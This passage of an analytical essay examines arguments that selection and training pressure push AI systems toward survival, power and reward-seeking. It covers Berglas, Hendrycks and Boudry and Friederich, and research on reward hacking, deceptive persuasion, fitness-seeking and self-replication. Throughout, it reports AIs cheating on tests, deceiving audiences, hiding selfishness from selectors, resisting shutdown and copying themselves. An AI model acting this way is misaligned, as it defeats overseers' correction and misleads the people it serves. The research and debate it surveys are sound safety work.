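Berglas replied that unstable values would drift until they reached the value of existence, and that selection would then keep them there. This assumes that each lapse is permanent, but a lapse lasts only if the deviant can outgrow whatever is removing it. Suppose one maker in a million lapses each round and the makers, still growing by 9%, remove 2% of deviants each round. The deviants' share then levels off at about one in 11,000. Another reader questioned whether values would drift towards existence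 in particular, because many different values are compatible with surviving and selection need not favour a precise one.

Berglas's reply is more convincing when AIs redesign themselves. Backup copies can reveal accidental damage, but not whether a deliberate improvement will have side effects. One reader observed that the current version would have to predict the behaviour of a successor more complex than itself, so it might fail to preserve a goal even if it wanted to. Another reader thought that an AI might not understand that it is part of the physical world, and so might not see that changes to its hardware could change its goals.

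A forum member called mwengler imagined an AI that wanted to make paperclips now, secure future production and keep the clips varied, and doubted that it could keep its core value fixed without becoming worse at surviving. The reply was that a paperclip maker could get any advantage of changing values without changing its own. If acting like an AI with changing values would produce more clips, it could choose to act that way. This is a good answer if the AI can tell which behaviour works, but mwengler's concern remains for an AI that can't.

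The objection seems stronger for an AI with a head start, because it could suppress rivals before selection had much time to act. But if a population lasts through thousands of redesigns, Berglas's reply seems stronger, because any redesign might introduce an error that policing misses.

### Effects of selection and goals of agents

Berglas uses "goal" to mean both what an agent is trying to do and whatever explains why it exists. Several readers objected to this. The chess computer Deep Blue would not have lasted long if it had played badly, but it had no goal of surviving. A programmer could also build an AI to finish one task and then shut itself down. Such an AI might leave few copies, but it would still have the goal its programmer gave it.

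Human behaviour is further evidence against a single super goal. When Berglas challenged readers to name a human goal that doesn't serve survival or reproduction, one offered suicide, self-sacrifice for strangers and celibacy. Berglas called these good counterexamples but said such behaviour was rare. He added that he meant the survival of genes or, for an AI, the survival of its code's lineage. Rarity is a reasonable defence of a claim about averages, but Berglas had claimed that every agent has this goal.

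The same reader argued that defining "survival" broadly enough to cover these cases would make the word meaningless. One person might try to live on by raising children, another by earning eternal life through celibacy, and a third by stocking a bunker with guns and food. If all three are pursuing survival, we can't predict whether an AI will befriend people or eliminate them just by knowing that it will pursue survival too.

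A narrower version of the argument withstands these objections and is plausible. One commenter restated it as a prediction that artificial agents will eventually converge on values that favour survival and reproduction, if selection has plenty of time and nothing else interferes. Agents would have at least these values and could have other goals too, as people do. Until then, other influences would dominate, including people's choice of assistants that seem friendly. This version doesn't predict what an AI will want when it is first built, or imply that every other goal will disappear.

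### The April 2026 version

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by a writer using the name lumpenspace, defends a similar prediction with a different end point. Lumpenspace accepts that a highly intelligent AI could have the goal of making paperclips, and disputes only that realistic training, self-modification and competition would be likely to produce one. Berglas expects selection to favor the goal of existing, but lumpenspace expects it to favor intelligence, because intelligence is "adaptation to adaptation itself" and helps in many niches, whereas a claw helps in one.

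The post identifies a disadvantage that Berglas left out. As a paperclip-making AI learns more physics, it must keep working out what counts as a paperclip under its new understanding, and a rival with no such goal avoids that work. The post doesn't estimate the size of this disadvantage, which might be tiny. In the contest between paperclip makers, a small disadvantage takes many rounds to matter, and modest policing can cancel it.

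According to the post, it is also contradictory to suppose that an AI could be reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But an AI could notice this and keep the goal anyway, as people do. Berglas, for example, wrote that his love for his two daughters might be a product of evolution, "but it is real to me".

The post uses human history as evidence that goals change as minds become more capable. People have invented birth control and built monasteries, and an urge to explore the next valley has grown into mapping radiation from the early universe. These examples support the claim but are awkward for Berglas, because many of these human goals have moved away from reproduction.

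Unlike Berglas, lumpenspace lists findings that would count against the argument. These include AIs that keep their exact training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat agents pursuing intelligence. lumpenspace considers the central difficulty to be that one AI could lock in a simple goal before selection can act.

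One reply questioned whether intelligence would win even with plenty of competition. Ants are very successful because they are well adapted to their surroundings. If small programs could copy themselves using very few resources and take useful mechanisms from competitors, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might outcompete a few very clever ones. lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That is a fair answer about control, but an AI could still lose much of its hardware to simple programs that have no goal of controlling anything.

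## Hendrycks's version and the effect of human choice

Berglas expects AIs to serve people only as long as people can switch them off. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety starts his argument earlier, when companies and armies are still choosing which AIs to use. He thinks competition would lead them to choose AIs that gradually take control away from people. He does not cite Berglas, though their arguments have much in common.

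### Hendrycks's two premises

Hendrycks's first premise is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. His second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, by which he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others. The AI need not intend this. An AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed may count as selfish even if it doesn't know what a person is. The power loom would also count as selfish by this standard, because it put weavers out of work. This broad definition makes the premise easier to accept and less alarming than it sounds.

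Unlike Berglas, Hendrycks checks Lewontin's conditions one by one. He points out that inheritance, which he calls retention, doesn't require copying. Even an AI that developers train from scratch inherits something if they reuse an earlier model's data or architecture. He thinks AIs will clearly meet the conditions, so the only open question for him is how strong selection will be. Selection would be strong if AIs adapt quickly, differ greatly or face intense competition.

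Hendrycks illustrates this with a hypothetical story. Companies give their AIs goals and limits, such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI has more options, so it tends to do better, and rivals must follow or lose business. As months pass without mistakes, companies stop checking the AIs' work and let them control bank accounts and hire staff. An AI that has become essential to daily operations is hard to switch off, so it stays in use longer than a less essential one.

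Armies face the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines leaders who are certain to lose a war without autonomous weapons but see a 10% chance of losing control of them. They might rationally take that risk, although everyone would be safer if neither side did.

### Kinship and reciprocity

Natural selection has also produced altruism. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for groupmates that failed to feed. Hendrycks therefore considers whether the processes that made animals altruistic could make AIs kind to people.

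One such process is kin selection. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives can spread if rB > C, where C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so if the helper loses one offspring, the sibling must gain more than two. Between an AI and a person r is effectively zero, so kin selection would not favour AIs that help people, however large the benefit. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) Two copies of the same AI would be very closely related, so kin selection would favour copies that help each other.

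Reciprocity protects people only while they have something to offer. Hendrycks notes, for example, that people seldom cooperate with ravens. He also doubts that groups of AIs and people would beat groups made up only of AIs. Like Berglas's case against altruism, this argument is much more convincing when applied to the time after people have lost their power than to the time before.

But an animal can be helpful without being related to us or expecting repayment. Sheepdogs help shepherds largely because people have bred the dogs that did. Critics of Hendrycks's argument have mainly asked whether the same could be true of AIs.

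### Fitness convergence

In an appendix, Hendrycks contrasts instrumental convergence with what he calls "fitness convergence". He argues that competing AIs will tend to acquire traits that help them spread, much as eyes evolved independently in different branches of life. The four traits he suggests are being useful, merely appearing useful, self-preservation and seeking power.

Hendrycks uses this idea to criticise the standard example of a paperclip maximiser. He thinks such an AI would not be very fit when competing with rivals that lack "such senseless obsessions". This is a short version of Berglas's contest between paperclip makers, and the same objection applies, since a maximiser could put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals.

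Hendrycks is more careful than Berglas about what fitness involves. An AI might spread its information better by giving resources to its offspring than by hoarding them, or by making varied offspring that don't all share one weakness. It might also sacrifice itself to save close relatives. Selection could therefore favour AIs that don't always protect themselves. This fits Berglas's super goal only if that goal means the survival of a lineage.

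Berglas wanted to stop the manufacture of faster chips, whereas Hendrycks proposes better training objectives, tools for inspecting what happens inside AIs, regulation like aviation's, and cooperation between countries to reduce competition. Hendrycks would avoid giving AIs rights for several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to decide which AIs spread. He also suggests an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that would restrain any member seeking too much power. He admits the coalition would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

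### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard these as a minimum. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who ranks evolving populations by how closely they resemble textbook natural selection. The relevant factors include how accurately individuals copy themselves and whether small changes produce small differences in fitness. For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important factor is whether an intelligent agent directs the process. They object that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will happen, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

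Their main comparison is with dogs. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and owners often kill dogs that attack people or prevent those dogs from breeding. This selection meets Lewontin's conditions as fully as life in the wild does, yet it produces the opposite of selfishness. They define a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. People also control the reproduction of AIs, since they decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-5, for example, did not come from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild.

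A domesticated AI could still be dangerous. Some breeders have selected dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with AIs. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer despite fierce competition between airlines, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and even its makers understand it poorly. But they add that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, though some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

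Aviation seems an unusually hopeful example, because a plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. If an AI deceives third parties on its owner's behalf, the owner may never find out and may even profit.

### Whether competition makes the choice

Hendrycks anticipated this kind of objection. In his appendix, he argues that people who seem to be in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. On this view, competition acts through people's choices, and he concludes that nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. A developer that bred selfishness out of its AIs might also lose to one that didn't.

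He is right that a single company has limited freedom. But his reply doesn't show that competition rewards selfishness, because success in a market depends on what buyers, courts and regulators reward. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether they can detect the traits they dislike. Suppose a hidden dishonest trait lets an AI make 10% more copies than its rivals in each round, and people discard any AI they catch. If d is the chance of being caught in a round, the trait's relative fitness is 1.1 × (1 − d). It spreads if d is below about 9% and declines if d is higher. Dog breeders can easily catch biting more often than that, but nobody knows how often people would catch a capable AI lying.

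An AI that understood how people were selecting it might also hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness the argument was supposed to explain. They add that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to an argument that relies on natural selection alone, but it is weaker if AIs have instrumental reasons to avoid replacement. Those reasons could provide the first motive to deceive, and selection by people who can't detect the deception could then preserve it.

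Berglas's comparison with apple trees implies that he, like Boudry and Friederich, expects AIs to do what people reward while humans control them. He differs from Boudry and Friederich in expecting that control to end.

### Sharing improvements

Boudry and Friederich's point that free exchange weakens selection among whole AIs applies to today's companies, which borrow each other's ideas and sometimes publish their models for anyone to use. Suppose one of two equally common AIs acquires a feature that makes it spread 10% faster. After seven rounds it will be almost twice as common as its rival (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). If the rival's developers copy the feature after one round, the first AI's lead stays at 10%.

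However, the feature has spread faster than it would have without sharing, since both AIs now have it. Sharing therefore protects the AIs and companies that would have lost, but it doesn't protect people from a harmful feature that helps an AI sell. Berglas drew the same distinction between competition among components and competition among whole AIs.

### Selection for pleasing an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win customers, voters or attention. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each wrote pairs of messages about real products, political candidates or news stories. GPT-4o-mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the messages in each pair. El and Zou trained the two small models on the winning messages and, in a second method called text feedback,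 also on the audience's comments.

They then compared the trained models with the originals on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against the original | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
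| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Misbehaviour rose in most cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gains in sales were not limited to the simulated audience.

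The experiment supports Hendrycks's claim that competition can favour dishonesty nobody asked for, but the effect varies a lot: Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in popularity. The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look neater than it is by pairing a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although these figures come from different training methods. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

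In this experiment, behavior that pleased the audience spread. The models had no opportunity to preserve themselves, so they are closer to Boudry and Friederich's dogs than to Berglas's AIs, although the audience, acting as the breeder, sometimes rewarded lying.

People's preferences can have less obvious effects when they are inconsistent. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of AI copies that people keep or discard according to what they reward. Suppose, for illustration, that people reward finishing a task in 80% of rounds and stopping to ask permission in the other 20%. All copies face the same situation in any one round, and only those that act as people want leave copies. A lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time people want it to ask. If a share f of its copies finish the task, its long-run growth depends on:

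0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f)

This is greatest when f is 0.8, so the fittest lineage takes each action as often as people reward it. A lineage that finished the task 99% of the time would shrink relative to the fittest one by about a third per round, on average. Selection by people could therefore preserve a behaviour they reward only occasionally, whether that is caution or flattery. An AI that could tell which action people wanted in each round would do better than either lineage.

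### Selection for reward

Developers also select behaviour directly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Several researchers now analyse this process with mathematics from population genetics. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits that the reward doesn't target. Such a trait can spread because answers that have it tend to score well.

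The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how strongly each batch of training pushes a behaviour:

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

π is how common the behaviour already is, Ā is its average advantage in reward, and κη is a constant for the training method. If two behaviours have the same advantage, one that appears in 20% of answers gets a push 20 times as strong as one that appears in 1%. Across 318 training runs, a related equation's predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. Changes to the reward also accurately predicted how far training suppressed misbehaviour, which is good evidence that developers can domesticate AIs in the respects they can measure.

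*Value Dynamics* describes a similar result for a model's values when a judge repeatedly chose among candidate answers. Two measurements from the first round predicted where a value would end up: how much the answers varied, and how strongly the judge's preferences correlated with the value.

Selecting for high scores may produce an AI that cares about scores. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that worked on the study, concluded that reinforcement learning can produce models that act against their developers' intentions when they expect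 a higher reward for doing so. The effect may not be general, because vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

Reward-seeking might plausibly spread because working out what the grader will reward could earn reward on every task, while a habit that suits one kind of task earns reward only on that kind. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring why traits spread in training. It also predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments,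 such as seeking reward.

An AI that seeks only reward need not seek to survive, since it would accept replacement if that earned the most reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* therefore distinguishes such an AI from one that tries to get its developers to select it for deployment. The second kind is much closer to what Berglas predicts, because it would want to be the version that continues.

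The clearest evidence so far concerns AIs' pursuit of high scores. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely cheat on tasks, for example by writing the answers to a test directly into a program, but the misbehaviour is "still somewhat incoherent". Evidence on whether such cheating leads to anything worse is mixed. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that models trained only with reinforcement learning cheated without becoming egregiously misaligned. It also reviews an Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat at coding went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. More varied safety training was one of three measures that countered this.

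Developers can also select for good traits. OpenAI researchers trained models in realistic scenarios, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and found broad improvements on other tests of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

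### AIs that reproduce without supervision

None of these experiments made models compete for hardware or copy themselves, so none shows selection for survival. Such selection would require what Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", when a domesticated population regains control of its own reproduction. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing time and money over many generations would be a grave danger. Such AIs might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off.

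Current AI agents can carry out many of the steps needed to copy themselves to another computer if they have access to their own files. Vallier (2025) has developed a theory of "strategic replicators", which pursue objectives and copy themselves, because game theory covers only the first behaviour and the theory of self-reproducing machines covers only the second.

Boudry and Friederich expect very intelligent AIs to plan their own evolution. That seems right for a single AI, but less so for several rivals. Governments plan their armies carefully, but arms races still push them to buy weapons they would prefer not to need. Competing AIs could likewise plan every change to themselves and still have to give up whatever made them less competitive.

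The loss of human control could also be gradual. Boudry and Friederich describe house cats as only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AIs could reach a similar state if people still formally approved each new model but relied on existing AIs to design, test and recommend it. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies in this direction, because checking the AIs' work takes time and a rival might skip it.
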